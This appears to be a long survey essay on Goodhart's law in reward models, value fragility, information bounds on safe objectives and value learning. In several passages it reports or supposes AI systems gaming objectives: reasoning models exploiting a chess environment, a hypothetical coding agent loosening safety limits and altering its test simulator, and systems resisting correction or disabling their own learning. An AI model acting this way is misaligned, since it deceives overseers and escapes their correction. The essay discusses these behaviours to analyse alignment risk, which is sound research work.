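How bad it would be to choose an average option depends on which options the system compares. If it compares policies that a sensible government might consider, an average one would leave the world much as it is. If it compares all the ways to arrange the matter in a galaxy, an average one is worth about nothing, as in the argument Carlsmith presents. A superintelligence's search would be closer to the second kind.

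Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in a common safeguard, which penalises a language model being trained to score highly for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective, because the model can raise its average score by very rarely producing a wildly overrated answer, which adds little to the divergence. In the example above, an error over 100,000 has a chance of one in 10^15. Raising that chance to one in 10,000 adds at least 10 to the average score but produces a KL divergence of only about 0.0024. Always picking the higher-scoring of two answers produces a divergence about 80 times as large.

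El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal with an upper limit, where value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the measurement errors follow an exponential distribution, stronger selection raises the expected value for a while and then makes no difference. If they follow a power law, like the 1/x³ above, the expected value rises and then drops sharply back to its starting point of 0.5. In their simulation, the drop occurred even though score and value had a correlation above 0.99 across all options.

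They suggest a rough rule for such cases. If the correlation is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent of options can be counter-productive, and at 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same formula, picking one plan in a million would require a correlation within about 5 × 10^−13 of perfect. The rule is far too strict for normally distributed errors.

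Heavy-tailed errors are also less dangerous if true value is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when both follow power laws and value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring options approaches 1, so extreme scores usually belong to extremely good options.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines the possible outcomes by what happens among options that score above a threshold as that threshold rises towards the highest possible score.

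| Case | Correlation between score and true value | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Any | Approaches its minimum |

Read literally, these definitions make every strong case weak as well. The example with normal errors is benign because the winner keeps improving, even though small differences among the top scores become less and less informative about value. The example with heavy-tailed errors is weak but not strong, because the winner's value falls to the average but not below it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for any case in which the correlation turns negative, so their goal that falls back to 0.5 is strong by their definition but only weak by the newer one.

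Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that error is independent of value. They first let value and error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If value varies more than error, the case is still benign, and the expected true value of options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

For example, if the variance of true value (a) is 1 and the variance of the error (b) is 0.5, true value makes up about 67 percent of a high score when the two are independent. The share is 62 percent if their covariance (c) is 0.3 and 78 percent if it is −0.3. Optimisation still helps under this kind of dependence, but by a different amount.

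Their other example illustrates the strong case. True value has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, the errors follow a power law, and the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors. In one version, options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. Giving the errors a lighter tail makes the value fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would lead one to expect. This single constructed example proves that the strong case is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is.

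Errors whose size depends on a plan's value can mislead a search even when every error is normally distributed. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exactly right for plans worth more than 1 or less than −1. For the ordinary plans in between, it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. A search through a million plans will almost certainly pick an ordinary plan, worth at most 1, because only ordinary plans can be overrated. The best plan is worth 4.9, and the system scores it correctly. The errors average zero at every level of value, so a check for bias would not detect the problem.

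El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result can be arbitrarily bad. In their construction, the errors again average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but worse options have heavier-tailed errors, so extreme scores come mostly from terrible options.

They also simulate a less contrived case, in which a system recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 recommendation algorithms underestimates this shift. It correlates at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, yet the algorithm it ranks first gives a satisfaction of 986, while the best available gives 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this as compelling evidence about real recommenders. The result is still a useful warning, because a system that remakes the world would have many more ways to change the people it is meant to satisfy.

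### Measurements on reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. A reward model does the same job as Kundu and colleagues' preference model, but normally learns from people's choices between answers. Testing whether a higher score means a better answer would require a great many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward.

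The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the language model and selects the one the proxy scores highest.

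With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold reward was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. According to this formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, for example, the best of about 5 million would be no better than an answer picked at random. That is an extrapolation well beyond the range they tested.

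Larger proxies and more training data produced higher gold rewards, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not over-optimise more, and its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence worked much like stopping early and did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

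Independent normal errors cannot explain this curve, because the gold reward would then never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors have some other distribution or that another kind of Goodhart effect is involved. Kwa and colleagues later examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They suspect that error depends on value, perhaps because the answers whose scores are most inflated have features that people dislike. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

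The gold model is itself a network, so the experiment measures how one network diverges from another. Both belong to the GPT-3 family of 2020, and the curve could turn at a quite different point for current systems. More recent models do still exploit flawed measures. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites experiments in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were instructed to beat a strong chess program. Once they inferred that they could not win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. These experiments confirm that capable models find such errors, but they do not provide a curve for predicting when more optimisation starts to do harm.

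### Which case fits a learned notion of the good

Maier and colleagues argue that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Optimisation stays useful only if errors have a thinner tail than true value. They think this is unlikely because human preferences are complex and the error can grow in any direction that the objective leaves unconstrained. They also argue that nobody can work out in advance where optimisation stops being useful, because that would require a formula for the true goal.

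Maier and colleagues are right that the breaking point is hard to find, but the step to the strong case is less convincing. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of value bring the result down only to the average. The result falls below average only if the most overrated options are also worse than average, and Maier and colleagues offer no measurement of whether they are.

If value adds up across lives, true value could have a very heavy tail, but errors about the best futures would be just as large. The theorem about two power laws therefore gives less reason for optimism than it seems to. For example, if the system fills a galaxy with digital minds that are supposedly happy but feel nothing, the error is as large as the entire score. If value instead has diminishing returns, large errors are a bigger problem, because true value can no longer grow large enough to outweigh them.

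Designers could also cap the score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score rules out their catastrophic result, but they warn that it can create new errors, since a share-trading system with capped rewards would ignore very large gains and losses. With a capped measure of the good, a wonderful future and a badly overrated one could both score the maximum, leaving the system no reason to prefer the wonderful one.

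A learned objective seems likely to have the most harmful kind of dependence. A network has the most evidence about familiar situations, so its largest errors will tend to concern unfamiliar ones, just as the errors in the adapted example concern only ordinary plans. A maximiser would then tend to choose strange futures partly because the network's estimates of their value are wrong. If strange futures are mostly mediocre or worthless by our standards, this is at least a weak case. It would be benign only if the network's errors stayed small far from its training data or the system allowed for its uncertainty there.

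The most direct evidence would come from repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with a better judge. Researchers would use a learned score of the good to select outcomes from larger and larger searches, then ask careful people to assess the winners without seeing the scores. The benign case would be favoured if the assessments kept rising, and the others if they levelled off or fell. It would be equally useful to check whether the most overrated outcomes are ordinary or bad, since this bears on whether a case is weak or strong.

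Researchers can also examine the tail of the scores, as Kwa and colleagues did, because light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors. But their main tests used only 30,000 and 16,000 samples, too few to reveal much about one-in-a-trillion outcomes. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, the score became negatively correlated with value only among roughly the top one in four million options, so a test on a hundred thousand options would have missed the problem.

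Even a very large test would need someone who could recognise a good outcome, and human judgement is probably least reliable about the strange futures that a superintelligence would rank highest. If the same kind of people who trained the network also assessed its top-ranked futures, they would also miss any error it had learned from them.

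## How much information a safe objective needs

Every remedy for these errors, such as more training data or more careful judges, gives the system more information about what people want. It is hard to tell how much would be enough, partly because an adequate description might have to be very long and a small mistake in it might do a lot of harm.

### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value is the claim that no short description of what we want is adequate. Arbital states it for an AI that has to act well without consulting people after it is built. The objective of such an AI would need to contain a large amount of data, even after the best possible compression. Value fragility is a separate claim about how quickly value is lost when the description is slightly wrong.

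The pessimistic argument works only if human value is both complex and fragile, like a very long password. Complex things are not always fragile. A photograph takes up millions of bits, but people can still recognise the scene if one dot in twenty is the wrong colour. Simple things can also be fragile, such as a short password that fails if one character is wrong. Arbital gives the example of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, and suggests that an AI with only 950 of the bytes might produce none of the value, rather than the 95 percent one might hope for.

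The case for complexity begins with an imaginary conversation in which designers explain to an AI what worthwhile happiness is. The AI first proposes the tiny reward programs and wired brains already described, then, after more corrections, a person in a perfect simulation. The designers explain that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer contains information the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

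Arbital adds a counting argument against slogans such as "maximise happiness". There are 2^80 times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as of 990 bytes, so hardly any of the longer strings can be compressed by even 1 percent. This would be decisive if human values were a random string, but evolution and culture produced them and may have left patterns that allow a shorter description. The argument is a good reason to distrust any particular slogan, but a weaker reason to think that no short description exists.

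In factual matters, a few principles, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, help with tasks as different as finding fruit and predicting the motions of the planets. If ethics has no such common core, an AI that answers one set of moral questions well may fail on the next. Arbital suggests being suspicious of an AI that seems to do well on new moral questions, since it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Language models have since generalised to ordinary moral questions better than one would expect from this argument, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, not from a short description of ethics.

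The claim that a safe objective must contain a lot of information has two limits. First, a fairly simple program might in principle pick out human values by re-running the evolution of a hundred billion intelligent species and choosing one that resembles us, but it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard all those minds. Second, the claim covers only objectives that state directly what is good, and an objective to learn this from people could be short.

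### One missing element

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* gives three examples of a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks one element.

- Without boredom, the mind finds a single highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Without contact with reality, it has the feelings of making a discovery, finding the perfect lover and helping a friend, but does none of these things.
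- Without any concern for conscious experience, it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

He does not think that every omission would be fatal, only that more than one would be.

Yudkowsky argues that trying new things, as boredom makes us do, is useful to a mind only up to a point. A gambler who faces a hundred slot machines with unknown payouts should try some of them and then keep playing the best. Most possible maximisers would likewise explore efficiently and then repeat the best option they had found. Evolution happened to give us a wish for steady novelty for its own sake.

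The examples convincingly show what a maximiser does with a good that its objective omits, and they agree with the earlier result that omitting a good is far worse than giving it a low weight. But people disagree about whether all three outcomes are bad. Carlsmith's friends would accept the endless repetition, and a hedonist would not object to pleasant feelings that correspond to nothing real. The third outcome comes closest to a total loss on everybody's view, but Carlsmith knows a few people who think consciousness matters much less than Yudkowsky does.

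### Learned descriptions and later correction

Carlsmith also mentions a reply by the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that these are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. In each case, somebody writes a description by hand and leaves out a whole item. Grace expects a system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples to come much closer. A person describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a neural network trained on photographs of faces rarely leaves them out. She adds that even a hand-written description might be quite good if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years, whereas the usual examples probably came from about an hour of imagining what could go wrong.

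The comparison with faces is persuasive for networks that generate typical examples, but a maximiser would search for the image that a face detector scored highest. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that people cannot recognise but that neural networks classified with high confidence. A learned objective is less likely to omit consciousness altogether, but it could likewise give its highest score to something that no one would call flourishing.

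Objectives learned from people's choices can also confuse means with ends, because those choices reflect beliefs about what leads to good things as well as views about what is good in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct a simple example in which confusing the two even slightly makes the optimised result very poor. They also discuss how a common way of learning rewards can cause this confusion. For instance, raters might prefer outcomes in which people have more money, because money usually helps. A system that learned to value money itself could keep accumulating it long after it had stopped helping anyone.

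Grace's other reply does not depend on how accurate the description is. The usual argument assumes that a system takes over abruptly and keeps its values forever. If AI instead becomes a growing part of the world's institutions, and people can still modify it or build replacements, the outcome depends on whether they can correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows. Laws and social pressure already restrain most of the corporations, political movements and individuals whose aims conflict with the general good. Grace thinks that even if correction eventually stopped with some errors left, the result might be a wonderful utopia, though not the best imaginable. That would be acceptable by the standard used here.

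Nobody has measured the two speeds. After noticing a failure, people also have to find its cause before they know what to change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that the cause can be the objective, what the system learned, how it carried out a task or some combination of these.

### A lower bound in bits

Mathematical models can show how accurate a description must be under given assumptions. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, one error was enough to cause a crash. They prove that in a world with a million possible states, one error can be enough to lead every strong optimiser to the worst state if people regard none of the states as perfect. If people regard 200,000 of them as perfect, a proxy must be wrong about at least 200,001 states before it is certain to have this effect. With fewer errors, some perfect states may still tie for the top score. An objective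 is therefore easier to get right if people would be fully content with many different futures.

Working out how likely harmful proxies are requires knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy. Cross and colleagues consider assuming that simpler proxies are more likely, but how simple a proxy is depends on the language used to describe it. Someone could make any proxy's probability as high or low as they liked by choosing the language.

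In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a result about every proxy that contains too little information.

1. A designer has a true reward function r*, which scores each outcome between −1 and 1.
2. The designer sends the system a message about r*, such as computer code, a written constitution or a set of choices between outcomes. The system turns this into a proxy reward function r̂.
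3. The system learns exactly how its environment turns policies into outcomes, and carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The designer must specify the objective before learning anything about the environment. Scoring only outcomes lets the designer reward a cure for cancer when nobody knows how to find one, but it also means the system is penalised for its methods only if they change the outcome.

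The model uses the two baselines described earlier. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best a policy can achieve with no information about the environment or r*. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result of maximising a reward function unrelated to r*. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the whole world into something people would find worthless. The safety threshold V†, below which a result is catastrophic, can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the system maximises an unrelated function.

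In one of their examples, a coding agent manages the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid works as it does today, and if it acts at random, it would struggle to get any change accepted. A superintelligent agent rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. The designer could forbid either trick after noticing it, but there are far too many such tricks to list in advance.

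Theorem 1 gives the minimum number of bits about r* that the proxy must contain if the system is to reach the safety threshold on average:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p

I is mutual information, the same quantity that appeared in the definition of empowerment, and the designer's message must be at least this long. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed system could bring about exactly that outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. In the formula, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. D is a divergence that measures how far the threshold is above the baseline:

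D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and the attainability is one in a billion. The first part of D is 0.5 × log₂ 500, or about 4.48. The second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or about −0.50. D is therefore about 3.98 bits. Dividing D by the attainability gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

Marklund and colleagues explain the division by attainability with a simplified case in which all the outcomes are sorted at random into a billion lists and the environment then makes only one list available. The system will pick whichever outcome on that list the proxy scores highest. The designer does not know which list it will be, so the proxy must rank a good outcome first on nearly every one. Outcomes on different lists are unrelated, so the designer has to supply about 4 bits for each of the billion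 lists.

The table, calculated from the formula, shows how the bound changes with each input.

| Safety threshold | Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | One in a billion | 500 megabytes |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | One in a billion | 66 megabytes |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | One in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | One in a billion | 92 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | One in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
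| 0.5 | 0.001 | One in a thousand | 500 bytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | One in a million | 500 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | One in a trillion | 500 gigabytes |

Attainability has by far the largest effect on the bound. Making it a thousand times smaller multiplies the bound by a thousand, while the same change to the baseline roughly doubles the bound.

Whether half a gigabyte is a lot depends on where the information comes from. A choice between two given outcomes supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying on such choices would need at least 4 billion of them. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 labelled comparisons in the experiment described earlier. But half a gigabyte is only about 500 long novels of plain text. Developers train language models on far more text than that, and much of it is about what people want, though it is very repetitive.

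Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for the coding agent. They treat each outcome as a full record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to write down, and they think a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula counts the bits needed to tell safe outcomes from unsafe ones, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to record one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long the records are. With a threshold of 0.5, D would reach a terabyte only if the baseline term were about 2^(−16 trillion). Safe outcomes might conceivably be that rare, but the length of the records doesn't show that they are.

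### What the bound assumes

Theorem 1 treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so the system can't infer anything about one outcome from learning that another is good. A designer would then have to score a peaceful city separately from the same city with one extra tree. Real preferences are not independent in this way. Preference models learn from some answers and then score new ones reasonably well, which would be impossible if the rewards were independent.

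Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalisation. They divide the outcomes into cells, where every outcome in a cell has the same reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the system could reach some outcome in the most attainable cell. For example, if a cell contains all the futures in which a city has reliable electricity, the system might be almost certain to reach one of them even though no particular future is likely.

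They argue that generalisation still wouldn't help much. If the environment has no randomness, and either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound is as large as before. But this assumption is extreme, and the bound is much smaller under the opposite one, that each outcome's attainability is independent of the others'. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. A cell of a million outcomes then has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an attainable one, and the bound falls from 4 billion bits to about 4,000. With a billion outcomes per cell, the chance is 63 percent and the bound is about 6 bits.

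Similar outcomes probably tend to be attainable together, so the truth should lie between these extremes. We don't know where, so we cannot say whether the second theorem requires a few bits or a few billion. Even a low bound would leave open whether any short objective is safe.

Since p depends on the *most* attainable cell, a single cell that the system can nearly always reach makes the bound tiny. One candidate is the set of futures in which the system switches itself off and the world carries on. An objective that rewarded only this could be short and safe, but nobody would build a superintelligence for it. Greater power also weakens the bound. A system that could bring about any outcome it chose would have an attainability of 1, so the designer would need to identify only one good outcome. This might still be difficult, but the designer would no longer need a billion alternatives in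 case the first was impossible.

The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of which outcomes are attainable. That seems doubtful, since people evolved and grew up in the actual world and learned to want many things that are possible in it.

The assumption of a fixed objective may matter most. The designer in the simplified case has to prepare a billion lists only because the message comes first. If the designer could wait until the system knew which list was available, and one outcome in a thousand were safe, about 10 bits would be enough to choose a safe one. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest letting the system keep learning what people want, through feedback on its actions, questions about outcomes it is unsure of, and its own observations. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. It could fail if the system acted before asking, or described the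 available outcomes misleadingly. They also prove that a system with limited power to optimise can improve on the contemporary value with very little information.

So the theorem is good evidence against writing an objective once and giving it to a maximiser that cannot generalise, but much weaker evidence against an objective that a capable network has learned and that people can keep correcting. Grace had in mind something close to the second kind of objective.

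### Slightly different values, including other people's

If values are fragile, differences between people's values are a danger as well as mistaken objectives. Carlsmith observes in *An even deeper atheism* that the extremal Goodhart argument sets no minimum on how different two sets of values must be for it to apply, so it applies between people too. Two classical utilitarians might agree about everything except the exact kind of experience that counts as the greatest pleasure. If each could optimise the whole future, they would fill it with different kinds of hedonium, and each might think the other's future nearly worthless. The argument could even apply to the same person before and after reading a book.

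Either most people are like paperclip maximisers by one another's standards, or something limits the value fragility argument. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser if they somehow gained that much power. If he is right, whatever limits the argument between people might also limit it for some AI systems. Defenders of value fragility could fairly reply that people have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which an AI lacks, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough.

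In later work, he separates value fragility from "extremely non-convergent reflection", the claim that people with slightly different desires and beliefs would still have different values after careful reflection. Either claim can be true without the other. Many different people might reach exactly the same values through reflection, even if any remaining difference would have been disastrous under strong optimisation. Or people might always end up with slightly different values, but like the futures that each other's values led to. We should expect to dislike a future optimised for somebody else's considered values only if both claims are true. He suspects that non-convergence is false, at least for small variations on a single person, though he had earlier called the hope that most people would converge convenient and undefended.

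He also gives cases in which fragility does not hold. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be delighted with the world that a paperclip maximiser creates, although the maximiser would be disappointed with a world that contained only one. Somebody who cares only about preventing suffering might not mind a universe full of staples, because staples do not suffer.

The more a system's values differ from human values, the less it has to optimise them before the results are bad. Even a moderate effort to make paperclips produces very little that people want, because paperclips have almost nothing to do with human values. It is much less clear how hard a system would have to optimise slightly mistaken ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty before its behaviour differed radically from what people wanted. The paperclip example can therefore make fragility seem more obvious than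 it is for a system that developers have trained to be good. The example also assumes that each extra unit of resources is worth as much to the system as the last. A system that got 99 percent of what it wanted from a small amount of resources would have much less to gain from the rest of the galaxy.

Many people feel that the danger would be smaller if several agents competed and no single one controlled the future. Carlsmith finds this plausible but has trouble explaining why. If three agents divided the universe, and one made paperclips, another staples and the third thumbtacks, people would be no better off than with paperclips alone. An agent that shared our values would help, but under strict fragility it would have to share them exactly. Readers of his work have suggested that agents who depend on one another have reasons to behave well, and that a group with many points of view is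 less likely to overlook something important. These seem to be real advantages, but the first requires people to keep enough power to be worth cooperating with.

One reader of *An even deeper atheism* objected that its argument would make ordinary population growth a disaster. Each new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet hardly anyone thinks their own interests would be better served if the Earth had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This is a good objection to the idea that adding powerful agents with different values always makes things worse, but it does not refute value fragility, because none of the 8 billion people can optimise the whole world. Carlsmith notes that people live together partly by making sure they never have to find out what any one of them would do with unlimited power.

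Fragility can also make mistakes harder to correct. If a system's values differ slightly from ours and it expects people to optimise the future intensely for human values, it will expect that future to be nearly worthless by its own standards. It then has more reason to resist attempts to change its objective, even if resistance might fail. This undermines both Grace's hope of gradual correction and the proposal that the system keep learning what people want.

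The conflict would be milder if each side gave some weight to how things went by the other's standards. Carlsmith calls this niceness, and says credible agreements to share power could have a similar effect. Niceness works best when one side's wishes need few resources. Forethought's common-sense utopia would fit inside a single solar system, so a superintelligence that reserved that much for people could use the rest of the galaxy for something they found worthless and still leave them with an acceptable outcome.

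## Telling a system how to find the good instead of defining it

An objective can be short if it refers to the good without describing it. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, takes an example from Bostrom in which a system's goal is to realise the values described in a letter inside a sealed envelope. The system can't read the letter, but it can guess at the contents, and it would think it fairly likely that harming people goes against those values. It therefore has a reason to be careful from the start. In this approach, which Bostrom calls indirect normativity, the designers specify how to find the good and leave the system to find it.

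To act before it knows the answer, the system can consider many possible objectives U₁, U₂ and so on. It scores an outcome w by

P₁U₁(w) + P₂U₂(w) + …

where Pᵢ is the probability, given w, that Uᵢ is the right objective. Suppose the system could cut down a forest for a gain of 5, and it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the forest is worth 100 to people and a 90 percent chance that it is worth nothing. Cutting it down has an expected value of 5 − 10 = −5, so the system leaves the forest alone until it learns more.

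This approach is vulnerable because the probabilities depend on w, which the system can influence. It might replace the letter with one that is easier to satisfy. Petersen uses the term "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, for an agent's general tendency to adjust what it wants to fit what it can get. The designers can remove this incentive by making the objective refer to the letter as it was when sealed. Replacing the letter would then only destroy evidence of what it said. Similarly, an objective based on what people want needs to refer to people as they are now, before the system can change them.

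### Learning from what people do

No such letter exists, so the system has to rely on other evidence about what people want. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers a system that learns to rate outcomes from examples that people have labelled good or bad. Such a system can learn the wrong rule even if every label is correct. In a well-known parable, a program is trained to spot tanks hidden in woods, but the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the rest on a sunny one, so it learns to detect brightness instead. Likewise, a system trained on labelled examples of happy and suffering people could learn that human-shaped things are good if they claim to be happy.

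The system could ask about such ambiguities, but it would have to identify which ones matter. Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another week asking about elevation, and has lost the programmers' interest by the time it asks whether the happy things need brains. A language model would probably ask about brains much sooner.

Soares also explains why a system might disable its own learning. Suppose it currently gives its highest rating to mechanical dolls that imitate happiness, and it predicts that more training would lower this rating. By its current ratings, more training is bad because it would lead to fewer dolls. The system with the envelope has no such reason to disable its learning, since evidence about the letter helps it achieve its goal.

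In inverse reinforcement learning, the system learns from behaviour instead of labels, by watching what people do and inferring which rewards would explain it. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned this into a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and updates them as it watches the person. If the person drinks coffee every morning, the robot learns to make coffee for them rather than to seek coffee for itself. The person also has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot about the reward function.

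The robot often has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2. Asking first, and going ahead only if the person agrees, is worth 6 minus any loss from asking. But if the robot is 99 percent sure that the person wants the plan, acting at once is worth 9.7 and asking first is worth 9.9 minus that loss, so it will not ask if the loss is more than 0.2. A robot that has become this confident for bad reasons will therefore not ask the question that would have revealed its mistake.

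### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

To infer rewards from people's choices, the robot needs to know how those choices depend on what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that it cannot learn this from behaviour alone, because many different combinations of preferences and ways of acting on them produce the same behaviour. For example, a man who smokes every day and often tells people he wants to quit may want to quit but lack the self-control, or he may want to keep smoking and say otherwise to please them.

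| How he chooses | What he wants |
|---|---|
| He always does what is best by his own standards | To smoke while telling people he wants to quit |
| Cravings often overrule his judgement | To be healthy |
| He always does what is worst by his own standards | The opposite of everything he does |
| He acts purely from habit | Nothing |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour, including what he says. But a system that accepted the first would bring him cigarettes, and one that accepted the second would help him quit.

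Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some of the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. The explanations in the first, third and fourth rows require only a description of his behaviour and a one-line rule. The explanation in the second row, which most people would believe, also requires an account of which of his choices are mistakes.

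Value learning could still work despite this result. People understand each other fairly well because they share assumptions about temptation, forgetfulness and politeness, and language models have learned many of these assumptions from human writing. But the assumptions are partly about values, since calling a choice a mistake implies a standard for better choices. If a system starts with the wrong assumptions, observing more human behaviour may not correct them.

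Petersen hopes to narrow the possibilities by giving a system many simple values at once. He calls such a system "miktotelic", from the Greek for a blended goal. He gives the example of a frog that snaps at any small dark thing that moves. It is unclear whether the frog is after flies or just dark spots. If it also needed to detect warmth, a certain smell and a buzzing sound, it would be much more plausible that it was after flies. Similarly, designers could reward a system for smiles, laughter, reports of happiness, ecstatic dancing, certain brain scans and a lack of coercion, with constraints on how these trade off. Petersen thinks the system might then look for a single phenomenon behind most of the signals, and so discover happiness.

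The proportions in the blend matter a great deal. Petersen illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen invented the scores for each job, and the last two columns give weighted totals.

| Job | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
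| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Petersen calls the difficulty of choosing the ingredients and their proportions the recipe problem. Cooks can improve a recipe by trial and error, but he expects that a failure with a superintelligence would probably leave no chance to try again. Many signals are harder to fake than one, but a superintelligence might still build minds that laugh, dance and produce the right brain scans without being happy. Blending signals prevents this only if the system's objective is the phenomenon that explains them, rather than the signals themselves.

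### What people would want if they knew more

A system that decides which of the smoker's choices are mistakes is already estimating what he would choose under better conditions, which is how ideal-preference theories define the good. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* names the philosophers John Harsanyi and Peter Railton as forerunners, because both appealed to what a better-informed version of a person would want.

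The best-known version for AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is really in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense his volition. To extrapolate it is to predict what Fred would choose if he were better placed to decide. Arbital lists three directions in which to do this:

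1. More knowledge, such as which box holds the diamond.
2. More arguments. Somebody who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.
3. More self-knowledge and self-control. Somebody who campaigns against green shoes might stop after seeing how much of the motive was bitterness towards people who wear them.

Yudkowsky also wanted to extrapolate how people would develop together, since nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.

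A system that follows CEV, like one that counts only today's desires, gains nothing by changing what people want. Arbital compares judging what is right to counting apples on a table. A pill that changes how many apples you see does not change how many there are.

### Conflicting wishes

People's extrapolated wishes may still conflict. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* proposes that the system act only where those wishes largely coincide. Almost everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, so the system would prevent that, but it would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

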